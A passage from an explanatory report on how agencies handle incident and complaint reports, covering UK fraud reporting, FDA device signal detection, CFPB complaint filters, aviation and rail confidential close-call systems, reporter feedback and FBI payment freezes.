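The latest official review, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* (April 2025), examined the quality of the data. People reporting online had to classify the offence themselves, using a list based on 62 categories of fraud. In the 13 months to March 2025, a quarter of all recorded offences were filed under "other fraud", and staff had to re-sort them by hand where they could. A 2022 study by Correia found that 36% of the "other" cases it coded were courier fraud, in which a caller poses as a police officer or bank official. The official list had no category for courier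 fraud, so a rule that selected reports by category could not have found these cases.

### What Report Fraud changed

Since Report Fraud took over in December 2025, victims no longer need to know the legal name for what happened to them. Hogan Lovells explained that they answer a series of questions that identify the type of fraud and direct them elsewhere if another agency should deal with it. Police forces also have access to the new analysis system, which addresses an old complaint from investigators that they couldn't search the bureau's database themselves.

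The new software also includes automated audits, which the old system lacked. Police plan to match victims' reports automatically against those from Cifas, a fraud prevention body whose members include businesses, and have staff check possible duplicates before cancelling any. ONS's *Improving the quality of fraud and computer misuse statistics* (2025) describes this as work in progress.

The most impressive figure so far is the fall in the average time to send a viable report to a local police force, from 37.25 days to 5.25. The Home Office minister gave it in answer to a parliamentary question (Jarvis (2026), in *Report Fraud*). The figure compares November 2024 to January 2025 with the same months a year later, and Action Fraud was still running for more than a month of the later period. The average also covers only reports that staff judged viable, so it could have fallen because the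 service worked faster or because it set aside more of the difficult cases.

The basic test for sending a case to a police force has barely changed. In May 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that a case goes to a force if it has enough evidence and a viable lead. It is still unclear whether reviewers now choose better cases, because police could not yet count total outcomes for January to March 2026, according to City of London Police's *City of London Policing Plan 2025 to 2028* (2026).

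Outside scrutiny will be limited too. The inspectorate has added fraud to the service review in its regular inspections of police forces, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS updates PEEL inspection programme*. But it has never inspected how the City of London Police records fraud, and ONS reported in December 2025 that the inspectorate had no plans to do so.

### Looking for signals in device reports

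Fraud reviewers look for reports that could lead police to a culprit. FDA staff also read individual device reports, but a single battery fire may have happened by chance. They can learn more by checking whether battery fires make up an unusually large share of the reports on one device.

Each report has codes for the type of device, what went wrong with it and what happened to the patient, so analysts can count how often each problem appears with each device. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of one product's reports that mention a problem by the share of all other products' reports that mention it. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set it out for drug safety in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*.

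| Invented figures | Mention a battery fire | Mention something else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug pump | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other devices | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

For the pump, the share is 20/400, or 0.05. For everything else it is 100/20,000, or 0.005.

proportional reporting ratio = 0.05 / 0.005 = 10

If the pump's reports had the same mix of problems as the others, about 2 of the 400 would mention a fire. Twenty do, which is a good reason to examine the batteries.

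A high ratio can also come from very few reports. One fire among 20 reports also gives a ratio of 10, but opening an investigation on that basis would be rash. Evans and colleagues therefore required at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a minimum score on a statistical test for chance. They tried this on 15 new drugs in the British reporting system and got 481 signals, which still took expert judgement to sort. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patient's illness, and 17%, or about 80, were new leads that needed further study.

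*Use of data mining at the Food and Drug Administration* (Duggirala and colleagues, 2016) describes a related but more conservative method that FDA analysts have used. This method moves a ratio closer to 1 when it is based on few reports, so a single fire can't put a device at the top of the list.

The ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the pump is ten times as likely to catch fire, because the calculation doesn't include how many devices are in use. Suppose there are 100,000 of the pumps and 500,000 of all the other devices together. Then 20 fires among the pumps and 100 among the others are the same rate, one for every 5,000 devices. The ratio is still 10 because the pump has few reports of other problems, which may just mean that it's reliable.

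Publicity can also raise the ratio. If a television programme about the pump prompts 30 more owners to report old fires, the figures become 50 out of 430 and the ratio rises to about 23, although no more pumps have burned. Duplicate reports inflate the ratio too. If the original 20 reports described only five fires, each reported by four people, merging them would leave 5 out of 385 and a ratio of 2.6. The ratio also depends on which devices the pump is compared with. Many medical devices have no battery, so almost any pump would look dangerous beside them. It would be fairer to compare the pump with other pumps.

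The FDA warns users of MAUDE that reports alone can't establish how often a problem happens or which device is safer. A high ratio is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but estimating the danger requires sales figures or hospital records.

### Deaths that companies filed as something else

Counting reports by code only works if the codes are right. Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*. They used software to search the written descriptions in MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases suggesting that a patient had died, then read samples to see whether one had. They estimated that about 31,500 reports of deaths had no category or were in another one, such as malfunction or injury. Reporters had labelled about 151,000 as deaths,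 so anyone who searched only that category would have missed roughly one in six reports of deaths.

Some manufacturers may choose "malfunction" honestly because they doubt their device killed the patient, but they also have an interest in the milder label. Either way, if reviewers read deaths first, a death labeled "malfunction" waits in a much larger pile. The agency can fix this with little effort by running the same kind of text search on every new report and having someone check the mismatches.

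Missing information is harder to fix, because sorting can't supply it. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 MAUDE reports on devices that use AI. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. A form for AI incidents would need specific fields for which model was running and what it did.

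### The CFPB's surge in complaints

The CFPB's problem is that a huge number of people use its complaint system, some perhaps in bad faith. Complaints more than doubled in 2025, to 6.6 million. Most were about credit reports, the records lenders use to judge borrowers. According to the CFPB, these complaints grew from just over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025.

The CFPB attributes much of the growth to abuse. It accuses some credit repair firms, which charge customers to improve their credit records, of using complaints as a business tool. It also blames social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that can act on a person's behalf, and new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. US law sets up a process for consumers to dispute errors directly with the credit reporting agencies, and the CFPB believes some firms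 and individuals use its portal to bypass that process.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The three big credit agencies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with a correction or other non-monetary relief, up from 1.3 million in 2024. If nearly all the new complaints were baseless, that number shouldn't have risen so much. However, the CFPB found that companies applied this category inconsistently, and an agency under pressure may delete an accurate entry because checking it costs more. The rise also extends beyond credit reports. Debt collection complaints nearly doubled in a year, and almost half of them were about debts consumers said they didn't owe, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*.

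The CFPB began tightening the portal on 4 February 2026, when it added pages of warnings telling consumers to go to the credit agency first. Consumers must also certify that they have done so (Cooley, *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*). On 24 June the CFPB announced broader changes (Orrick, *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system*, 2026). The table lists the main filters and the kind of genuine complaint that each might stop. The cases in the last column are hypothetical.

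| Filter | Status in June 2026 | Who else it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer must have disputed the error with the credit agency first | In place | Someone who doesn't know how to open a dispute |
| Online account holders must verify an email address and a mobile number | In place | Someone without their own mobile phone |
| Software checks the consumer's address | Planned | Someone who has just moved or has no fixed address |
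| Credit agencies can return a complaint if there was no earlier dispute | Under consideration | Someone whose dispute the agency failed to trace |
| Companies can return complaints from people who seem to be abusing the system | Under consideration | Someone who keeps complaining because the error keeps coming back |

Other changes should improve the data without turning anyone away. Companies have a new manual for labeling their responses, and the CFPB is building software links to send them complaints more efficiently. It has also added clearer options for people who complain on someone else's behalf and is preparing guidance for groups such as the adult children of elderly parents.

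Critics quoted by National Mortgage News said the February warnings add "friction" that will deter people with real complaints. Consumer advocates have similar worries about identity checks, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*. The credit agencies' trade group had lobbied for these measures, asking for a prominent notice, two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints per phone number, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. The measures may still be justified, because millions of baseless complaints slow down the response to real ones, and many complaint systems ask people to try the company first.

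The prior-dispute rule has a more specific weakness because it relies on the word of the company the complaint is about. According to the Native American Financial Services Association, the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the credit agency says the consumer never disputed the error. If an agency loses disputes or can't match them to the right person, complaints about that failure would be stopped too. The CFPB could guard against this by letting consumers upload proof of the dispute and by checking a random sample of the stopped complaints. Without such a check, a fall in complaints could mean either less abuse or fewer people getting through.

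### Letting software do the sorting

Software that reads the whole report could fix some of the problems with Britain's points system, such as its failure to count an account number entered in the wrong box. Scholes suggested using machine learning to find low-scoring reports that resembled cases reviewers had seen before. The risk is that a program that learns from past decisions will also miss whatever those reviewers overlooked.

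Software that sorts reports by severity can miss a serious report or waste a reviewer's time by flagging a minor one. Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017) measured both errors in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports by type and severity*, using software trained on Australian hospital reports. On a realistic mix of reports, the software found 83% to 84% of the most dangerous incidents, but only 7% to 11% of the reports it flagged as most dangerous really were. A reviewer would have had to read between 9 and 15 flagged reports to find one of these incidents.

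Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the unflagged reports. Reading 15 reports to find one extreme danger is worthwhile if the alternative is reading hundreds. Leaving a sixth of the reports of extreme danger unread is much harder to defend, so this software would have been more useful for deciding which reports to read first than for deciding which to close.

Language models can also extract details from reports, beyond assigning each one a category. In *AE-GPT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-3.5 to pick out the symptoms described in US reports about flu vaccines. On a score that counts both missed and wrongly added symptoms, with 1 as perfect, the model got 0.70 when its answer had to match a human's exactly and 0.82 when a partial match was enough. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so these results are a poor guide to what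 an agency could achieve today. An agency should still test a model in a similar way, using the agency's own reports and counting both kinds of error.

People who file reports are using language models too. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints to the CFPB for shifts in word use typical of language models. They estimated that by late 2024 a model had helped to write about 18% of the text. Their method estimates a share across many complaints and can't reliably identify which ones a model helped to write.

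A complaint written with AI isn't necessarily false. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023) found that complaints probably written with a model's help were more likely to win relief from the company. People who use these tools may differ in other ways, but clearer writing is a reasonable explanation, and it would most help people who struggle to write formal English. A filter that rejected AI-written complaints would exclude those people along with the credit repair firms.

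A long, fluent complaint no longer shows that anyone put effort into it. Reviewers can instead rely on checkable details, such as a transaction number or the date of an earlier dispute. A bulk sender can invent these too, but the company or bank can compare them with its own records.

### How failed triage shows itself

A growing backlog is the most visible sign that an agency has more reports than it can handle. Irish police had more than 60,000 fraud offences waiting in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Garda may seek legislative change to address backlog* (2026). The age of a backlog is more informative than its size, since 10,000 reports from yesterday are a normal day's work for a large agency, while 500 from last spring indicate a delay. The CFPB now counts a complaint as part of its backlog only after 30 days. This is a sensible way to separate delay from routine work, but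 it also lowers the total without anyone having dealt with a complaint, so comparisons with earlier figures need care. Even 30 days is far too long to wait when a bank could still freeze a fraud victim's payment.

Misrouting is easier to miss, because every agency involved can show that it passed the case on promptly. In 2018 British police forces often sent cases back to the fraud bureau and asked it to try another force. The bureau took up to four weeks to answer some of these requests, and in many cases nobody told the victim. Inspectors also heard of large frauds "bouncing around" between agencies because no agency had to decide who should take them. Reports can also go missing on the way in. Scholes cites one large police force that recorded about 2,500 fraud and computer crimes without passing them to Action Fraud. Useful measures would be the share of cases that are sent back and the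 number of days before a case reaches the team that finally handles it.

Serious reports that turn up late are the most damaging sign that sorting is failing. *Scam victims ignored by police fraud reporting system*, an investigation by the British consumer group Which?, described a solvable case that was never investigated. It also found that the City of London Police would not guarantee that a person reads every report. No agency of that size could promise this, so it is better to demand that the agency know what it is leaving unread.

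An agency can check whether it has missed serious cases by reading a random sample of the reports it set aside. In 2017-18 Britain's fraud bureau left about 150,000 reports unreviewed. Suppose it had read 300 of them at random and found no serious cases. By a standard statistical rule, it could then have been 95% confident that serious cases made up no more than about 1% of the unreviewed reports, or about 1,500. At 20 minutes a report, this would have taken 100 hours. Reading 3,000 reports and finding no serious cases would have lowered the limit to about 150, but taken 1,000 hours.

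## Protecting reporters and telling them what happened

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in poor visibility, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to send the details to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

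A crew that reports such a near miss has to admit to a mistake that may have gone unnoticed, and gets nothing obvious in return. People keep reporting if it won't ruin them and seems worth the trouble. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists protecting reporters, giving them feedback, and collecting and analysing their reports as the three main things a safety reporting system has to get right.

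### How aviation's system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 but expected to receive more reports if somebody else collected them. It asked NASA, which does not police pilots or airlines, to do so. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, while NASA funds the director's post to keep the system independent (NASA, 2017).

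Anyone can file a report. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. A controller told him to remain clear of some restricted airspace, but another radio call blotted out part of the message. He thought he was cleared to enter, and clipped a corner of it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report like his:

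1. The pilot sends NASA a form. The top part, called the ID strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and to the FAA. Both kinds go out with the names still on them.
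3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identities and alerts whoever can fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event, and may phone the pilot to clear up details.
5. NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved. It stamps the ID strip with the date, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts code the most useful reports for a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

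Deleting names is not always enough to hide a reporter's identity, because an unusual aircraft at a small airport could identify its pilot. Experts therefore decide case by case which details to remove while keeping the safety content, according to NASA (2021). The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

### What the immunity covers

Pilots get two protections. The FAA promises not to seek their reports or use them as evidence in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It also waives the penalty in some cases that it learns about from another source. If a controller had seen Accascina's aircraft on radar and reported him, the FAA could still have ruled that he broke the rules. It would not have fined him or suspended his licence, as long as he met these conditions:

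- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- No FAA enforcement case had found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot could prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned ID strip supplies that proof. It also means that only the pilot holds the record linking a name to the report.

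The waiver gives careless pilots a reason to report even if they have no interest in improving safety, which probably helps explain why NASA receives so many reports. It received 8,846 in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976.

### How lessons reach other pilots

NASA has to persuade others to fix reported hazards because it can't repaint a runway or correct a chart itself. It has issued over 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked closed pavement, because pilots might miss it in bad weather. Another led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. Most reports don't lead to such specific changes, but NASA publishes instructive ones in a monthly newsletter, which gets about 1.5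 million reads a year.

A trusted system can still fail if the regulator doesn't use what it collects. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB (2026) found that aviation reporting systems had received, on average, more than 18 reports a year of close calls between planes and helicopters near that airport. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA didn't analyse the available data sufficiently or act on it in time. FlightGlobal reported that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told journalists the NTSB's figures came from a voluntary system "that FAA could have used any time".

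### Why most railroads stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on ASRS and started it as a pilot in 2007. Railroad workers report close calls to NASA, such as a train exceeding a temporary speed limit. NASA removes the workers' identities and sends each report to a peer review team at the railroad. The team, which usually includes managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector, looks for the cause and recommends a remedy.

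By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads had joined, and those 23 employed about 23% of eligible workers. None of the seven largest freight railroads had joined.

| | ASRS (aviation) | C3RS (rail) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Workers covered by their railroad's agreement |
| Who has to agree to take part | FAA and NASA | FRA, each railroad and usually its unions |
| Who gives up the power to punish | FAA | FRA and the railroad |
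| Usual deadline for protection | 10 days | 3 working days |
| Who looks for remedies | FAA and others whom NASA alerts | The railroad's peer review team |
| Reports in public database (September 2022) | About 220,500 | About 17,500 |

ASRS and C3RS differ mainly in who has to give up some power to punish. For ASRS, the FAA could waive its own penalties without asking the airlines. C3RS requires a railroad to give up some of its power to discipline its own staff, and any railroad can refuse. The Aviation Safety Action Program also depends on agreements with individual companies, so it is a fairer comparison for C3RS than ASRS is.

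GAO interviewed 14 railroads that had stayed out or left. Ten said they already had their own reporting systems, and six objected to the limits on discipline. Five thought the information would arrive too late, since NASA holds each report for at least 30 days to hide who sent it. Five doubted that reports would stay confidential. One small railroad said it had so few employees and incidents that it would be difficult to disguise anybody.

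The railroads' own systems may not be an adequate substitute. Unions say workers are reluctant to use company hotlines because they fear retribution, according to Fortune's *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023). Lessons from a company hotline also tend to stay inside the company, as the warning did before the TWA 514 crash.

The largest railroads promised to join C3RS in March 2023, a month after a train derailed in eastern Ohio and released toxic gases. By August 2025 none had fully joined, though BNSF and Norfolk Southern had run partial trials, Kelley (2025) reported. BNSF's trial ended that September after the company, the dispatchers' union and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) failed to agree on an extension, according to the American Train Dispatchers Association's *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF, but continue at NS* (2025). Norfolk Southern and the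 union extended their trial to August 2026. In March 2026 the FRA's *Participating Railroads* listed 22 participants, including Norfolk Southern, which was still only a pilot participant.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has since made it easier for railroads to join C3RS. Participating railroads used to need a waiver from the rule that makes them revoke a driver's or conductor's certificate after certain violations. FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) added the C3RS exception to the regulations, so railroads no longer have to apply for a waiver. This saves paperwork but doesn't require any railroad to join.

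Even where a large railroad takes part, its workers may not trust the promise of protection. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) followed a trial at three terminals of a large freight railroad. Review team members described workers as wary about confidentiality and discipline, and said that many reports had too little detail to analyse easily. The trial was due to last only 12 months, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had some reason to wait before trusting it. Workers who missed the two days of informal briefings, held between jobs, may never have heard how the trial worked.

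### What anonymity costs an investigator

Reporting can be open, confidential or anonymous. In an open system, the people who handle a report, and sometimes others, can see who made it. In a confidential system, only the body that receives the report can see this. In an anonymous system, no one but the reporter knows who made the report.

Investigators can learn most from an open report, because anyone on the case can question the reporter and check the story. But people who fear retaliation may say nothing, or report only the safer kinds of incident. Confidentiality keeps reporters available for questions, but the investigator may have to go through an intermediary, whom reporters must trust to keep their identity secret. Nobody can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions unless the system provides a way to reply. Wei and Heim note that this can make investigations difficult or impossible,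 and that some people remain afraid even when they report anonymously.

ASRS reports are confidential at first and later become anonymous. NASA can phone a pilot while it still has the ID strip, but after returning it, NASA no longer knows who filed the report. Its analysts therefore have to notice any missing information before they return the strip.

C3RS reports often lack details that review teams need. One team received a report that read only "I was speeding", so it couldn't tell why. NASA officials told GAO in March 2022 that 73% of the past year's reports had needed a call back, and that 60% of those calls succeeded. On those figures, about 29 in every 100 reports went to a review team with NASA's questions unanswered. Calls failed because workers ignored unknown numbers, worried about confidentiality or were on shift, when federal rules often require phones to be off.

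Confidentiality is more limited for FDA device reports. Doctors and patients who report voluntarily can ask the FDA not to give their names to the manufacturer. FDA staff can still contact them, but the manufacturer, which has to investigate the device, may not be able to.

Companies that must report by law rarely get anonymity, and it would make little sense for them because a regulator can't inspect a factory or order a recall without knowing whose product failed. Companies can more usefully ask the regulator to remove their names before it shares the lessons with competitors.

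### The dispute over safe harbours

Supporters say safe harbours reveal problems that nobody in charge would otherwise hear about. Seven of the eight participating railroads that GAO interviewed said this had happened. At one, managers learned from reports that workers had violated a temporary speed restriction, and the railroad took steps to prevent more violations. According to CBS News, the NTSB has said that a programme like C3RS could have prevented accidents in 2013 and 2016 that killed three people and injured more than 100. Nobody knows, though, whether a worker would have reported the right problem in time.

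Critics worry that the same promise shields people who deserve punishment. The cost depends on how many violations the authority would have discovered anyway.

Suppose pilots break a rule 100 times in a year, and the regulator would catch 10 of them without any reports. It introduces a safe harbour and receives 50 reports. If these are a fair sample of the violations, about 5 come from pilots it would have caught, so it waives 5 penalties and learns of 45 violations it would have missed. But pilots who know that a controller saw them have the strongest reason to file. If all 10 pilots it would have caught file reports, the regulator still learns of 40 new violations, but it waives all 10 penalties and no longer punishes anyone for breaking the rule.

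The example leaves out any change in behaviour. Pilots might take less care if they expect no penalty, or more care after reading about each other's mistakes.

Rail companies have focused on repeat violators. Their trade group wanted the right to discipline workers who report the same violation more than once within five years, and said that aviation had such a rule. The FAA's rule for ASRS differs slightly in that filing a report doesn't count against a pilot, but a finding of violation in an FAA enforcement case does, even if the FAA waived the penalty. A pilot can therefore keep this protection after reporting many mistakes that the FAA never learns about from another source.

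It is unclear how often workers abuse the protection. A member of FRA's working group on C3RS, writing for the Rail Passengers Association, says the railroads kept warning about "repeat offenders" but could never give an example of one who had used confidential reporting to avoid legitimate discipline. The writer supports C3RS, and abuse would be hard to document because NASA removes the names. Still, the railroads were asking for a major exception, so they should have been able to offer some evidence for it.

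### The usual compromises

Most safe harbours exclude deliberate violations and crimes. C3RS also excludes events involving alcohol or drugs, injuries, releases of hazardous material, and accidents serious enough that the railroad must report them to FRA. These exclusions limit what people can learn from the reports, since a driver who has hurt someone may know exactly why it happened. But most people would find it hard to accept a rule that let someone who caused a serious injury escape punishment by reporting it.

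C3RS deals with the problem of workers who report only because they were caught. It gives no protection if a manager or an FRA inspector saw the event as it happened. ASRS has no such exclusion, so a pilot can file after realising that a controller noticed.

A worker can also lose protection by deliberately leaving something important, such as drinking on duty, out of a C3RS report. NASA decides whether to accept the report, but the peer review team can still refuse protection if it later discovers the omission. FRA calls this situation highly unlikely, and argues that without this power the main remedy for bad faith would be to end the whole programme at that railroad, which would punish honest workers too.

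Any condition on protection can cause disputes about who qualifies. At one railroad, 8% to 10% of reports described events that managers already knew about and for which discipline was pending. The review team spent most of its meeting time deciding whether those workers qualified for protection, which left less time to discuss the causes of the other reports. A narrower safe harbour may be fairer, but it can draw a safety team into deciding who can be disciplined. Precise definitions would help, as would having someone outside the team decide who is eligible.

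Separate channels avoid some of these problems. ASRS doesn't replace the reports that aviation law requires, so an airline must still report an accident even if one of its pilots has also written to NASA. NASA says ASRS is not a system for enforcement or whistleblowing. The FAA can investigate using evidence from other sources, while NASA's analysts concentrate on what other pilots can learn.

The case for a safe harbour is weaker when the authority cannot independently see what happened. Air traffic controllers can often see an aircraft stray off course, but one reader of Accascina's essay objected that nobody has a comparable view inside an AI company.

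### Four kinds of feedback

Protection removes a reason to stay silent, but people also want to know that somebody read their report. The authority can give four kinds of feedback. It can acknowledge that the report arrived, give updates on who is handling it and what they are doing, and tell the reporter what happened in that case, even if nothing did. It can also share what it learned from many reports, which also reaches people who never filed one.

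| System | Acknowledgement | Progress | Individual outcome | Lessons for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB complaints | Yes | Online tracking and email updates | The company's response | Public database and reports |
| IC3 | Confirmation on filing | No | Only if an investigator makes contact | Annual report and public warnings |
| FDA, voluntary reports | Yes | Contact only if the FDA needs more information | No | Safety notices and public database |
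| ASRS | Returned ID strip | No | No | Alerts, newsletter and public database |

A system can do well without offering all four. ASRS can't tell pilots what happened to their reports, because NASA has destroyed the record of who sent them. Instead, pilots can read the ASRS newsletter and see that NASA uses reports like theirs. That is probably enough for a pilot who wants safer airports, but it would be little comfort to someone reporting the loss of their savings.

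### What consumers, victims and patients hear

The CFPB gives individual reporters the most information. Consumers can follow a complaint online while the company has 15 or 60 days to respond, and they then have 60 days to comment on the response. The deadline helps because it applies to the company, which usually has the account records and can correct an error without waiting for an investigator.

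Relief is fairly common, although most of it isn't money. In 2025, the three big credit agencies closed many complaints with a correction or other non-monetary relief. Those complaints equaled about 32% of all complaints the CFPB received that year, down from about 41% in 2024. More people got something changed in 2025, but the share fell as total complaints doubled. These percentages are rough because they compare three companies' closures with complaints about every company, and they rely on the companies' own inconsistent labels.

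Victims of online fraud hear much less. IC3 warns victims that it won't contact them, which is discouraging but at least honest. An investigator at another agency may still contact them, perhaps months later, but in the meantime they can't tell whether anyone has taken the case.

In Britain the silence led to more complaints, partly because victims had expected more. The name Action Fraud suggested that someone would act on their reports. In 2019 The Times reported that call handlers had misled victims into thinking police would investigate when most cases would go no further. Victims might also keep waiting for a call from a local force that had sent their case back to the fraud bureau without telling them.

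Report Fraud warns victims that it may not pass their case to the police. It could also tell each victim when it has decided not to, and why. "The suspect appears to be abroad and we found no lead in Britain" is bad news, but it lets the victim stop waiting and concentrate on dealing with the bank. Sending the message would take little work, since a reviewer or software has already made the decision.

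When patients and clinicians report a faulty device, the FDA acknowledges their reports and says it will contact them only if it needs more information. It doesn't tell a nurse whether her report about a drug pump contributed to a recall two years later. Telling her would often be difficult, because a recall may follow hundreds of reports and the manufacturer's own tests. But when the FDA acts on a fault, it could write to everyone who reported it. The nurse would then know that the problem was real, even if nobody could say how much her report had mattered.

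### Lessons that don't travel

Authorities can also fail to spread lessons they have already learned. At one terminal in the large railroad's C3RS trial, the review team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem, and corrected it. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably used the same terms. It had not recommended the change elsewhere because it either knew too little about the rest of the railroad or lacked the authority.

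GAO found the same weakness nationally. NASA wrote a quarterly C3RS newsletter, but most issues weren't posted on its website or FRA's. At an annual meeting, participating railroads described successful fixes, such as platform markers that helped drivers stop where every door could open safely. FRA published nothing from the meeting for railroads that hadn't attended. The railroads FRA most needed to persuade therefore saw little evidence that C3RS worked. FRA accepted GAO's recommendations, and NASA agreed to put the newsletters online.

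Workers also notice some fixes more easily than others. A driver will notice a new signal, but may never connect a revised procedure with a report from last year unless the railroad points it out. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, classified the corrective actions that participating railroads had recorded. About 44% were administrative or organisational and only 16% were engineering changes.

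### Does feedback bring in more reports?

FRA's evaluators believe that trust grows when workers see that colleagues who report aren't disciplined and that the railroad fixes the problems they report. This is plausible, but the evaluation had no comparison group. Hospital research offers a better test because hospitals have tried to change how often staff report and measured the results.

Staff say they want feedback. Taylor, Brownstein and colleagues (2004), in *Use of Incident Reports by Physicians and Nurses to Document Medical Errors in Pediatric Patients*, asked 200 doctors and nurses at a large children's hospital what would increase reporting, and 140 replied. About 64% chose regular feedback on reported errors, 55% chose evidence that reports had changed the system, and 51% chose feedback on individual events. Being taught which errors to report was slightly more popular than any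 of these, at 65%.

A larger Australian survey, *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Sue Evans and colleagues, 2006), had a similar result. Among 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six hospitals, the most common barrier to reporting was lack of feedback, named by 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses.

These surveys record opinions, which may not predict what people do. A doctor who doesn't report because the form takes too long may blame the lack of feedback because that sounds more respectable. Someone who does want a reply may get one and still be too busy to file another report.

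Evans and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007). They compared reporting before and during the study in 10 hospital units that changed their reporting arrangements and 10 that didn't, so a rise across all the hospitals wouldn't look like an effect of the changes. The changes included intensive staff education, a one-page form, a telephone reporting line, a new way of managing reports, and more feedback.

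Reporting rose in the units that made the changes. Staff on inpatient wards filed about 60 more reports for every 10,000 days patients spent in a bed, compared with the control wards, which is about 66 more a year for a full 30-bed ward. Emergency department staff filed about 40 more for every 10,000 patients. Some of that increase came from doctors, who had previously reported very little.

The study shows that a programme including feedback can raise reporting, but not that the feedback was responsible, because staff also got training and easier ways to report. The one-page form seems to have mattered, since staff used it for 1,005 reports and the telephone for only 264. Anonymous reports also increased, so protection may have played a part. The researchers didn't assign units to the two groups at random, and the results varied a good deal between types of unit.

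A hospital could separate these effects by giving every ward the same form and training, then randomly choosing half the wards to receive feedback. It should count both the total number of reports and the number with enough detail to act on, since feedback that explains what was missing might improve the next report without increasing the total.

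## Acting on cybercrime reports: frozen payments, investigations and prosecutions

Police can rarely reach an online fraudster quickly, but they can sometimes reach the stolen money, because it often passes through a regulated bank.

### How police freeze a payment

In August 2025, homebuyers got an email that seemed to come from their lawyers and wired more than $449,000 to the wrong account. After discovering the fraud, they told their bank, and their lawyers separately tried the receiving bank without success. The buyers then complained to IC3. Its Recovery Asset Team, which the FBI set up in 2018 to contact banks about stolen payments, asked the receiving bank to freeze the money. The bank replied that the full sum was still in the account and on hold. The FBI doesn't say whether the bank had already held the money because of the earlier warnings.

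The FBI calls this procedure the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. For a payment inside the US, FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and the annual report describe roughly these steps:

1. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment. They also ask for a letter of indemnity, which promises to cover the other bank's losses if the recall turns out to be wrong.
2. The victim files a complaint with IC3, including the full transaction details.
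3. The Recovery Asset Team checks whether the case meets its criteria. If it does, the team sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.
4. The bank replies, and the team tells the local FBI office. If the thief has already moved the money and someone can identify the next account, the team tries that bank too.
5. The money goes back to the victim, which may take a court case.

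If the money has gone abroad, the team works through the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FBI staff posted overseas and foreign police.

The home buyers, their lawyers and the FBI team could all name the account, but only the team had a contact at the receiving bank whose job was to deal with it. A report is most likely to lead to action when whoever receives it has a way like this to get something done and can use it quickly. This doesn't have to be a legal power, since the FBI team only asks for the freeze and the bank carries it out.

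### What the FBI's 58% success rate means

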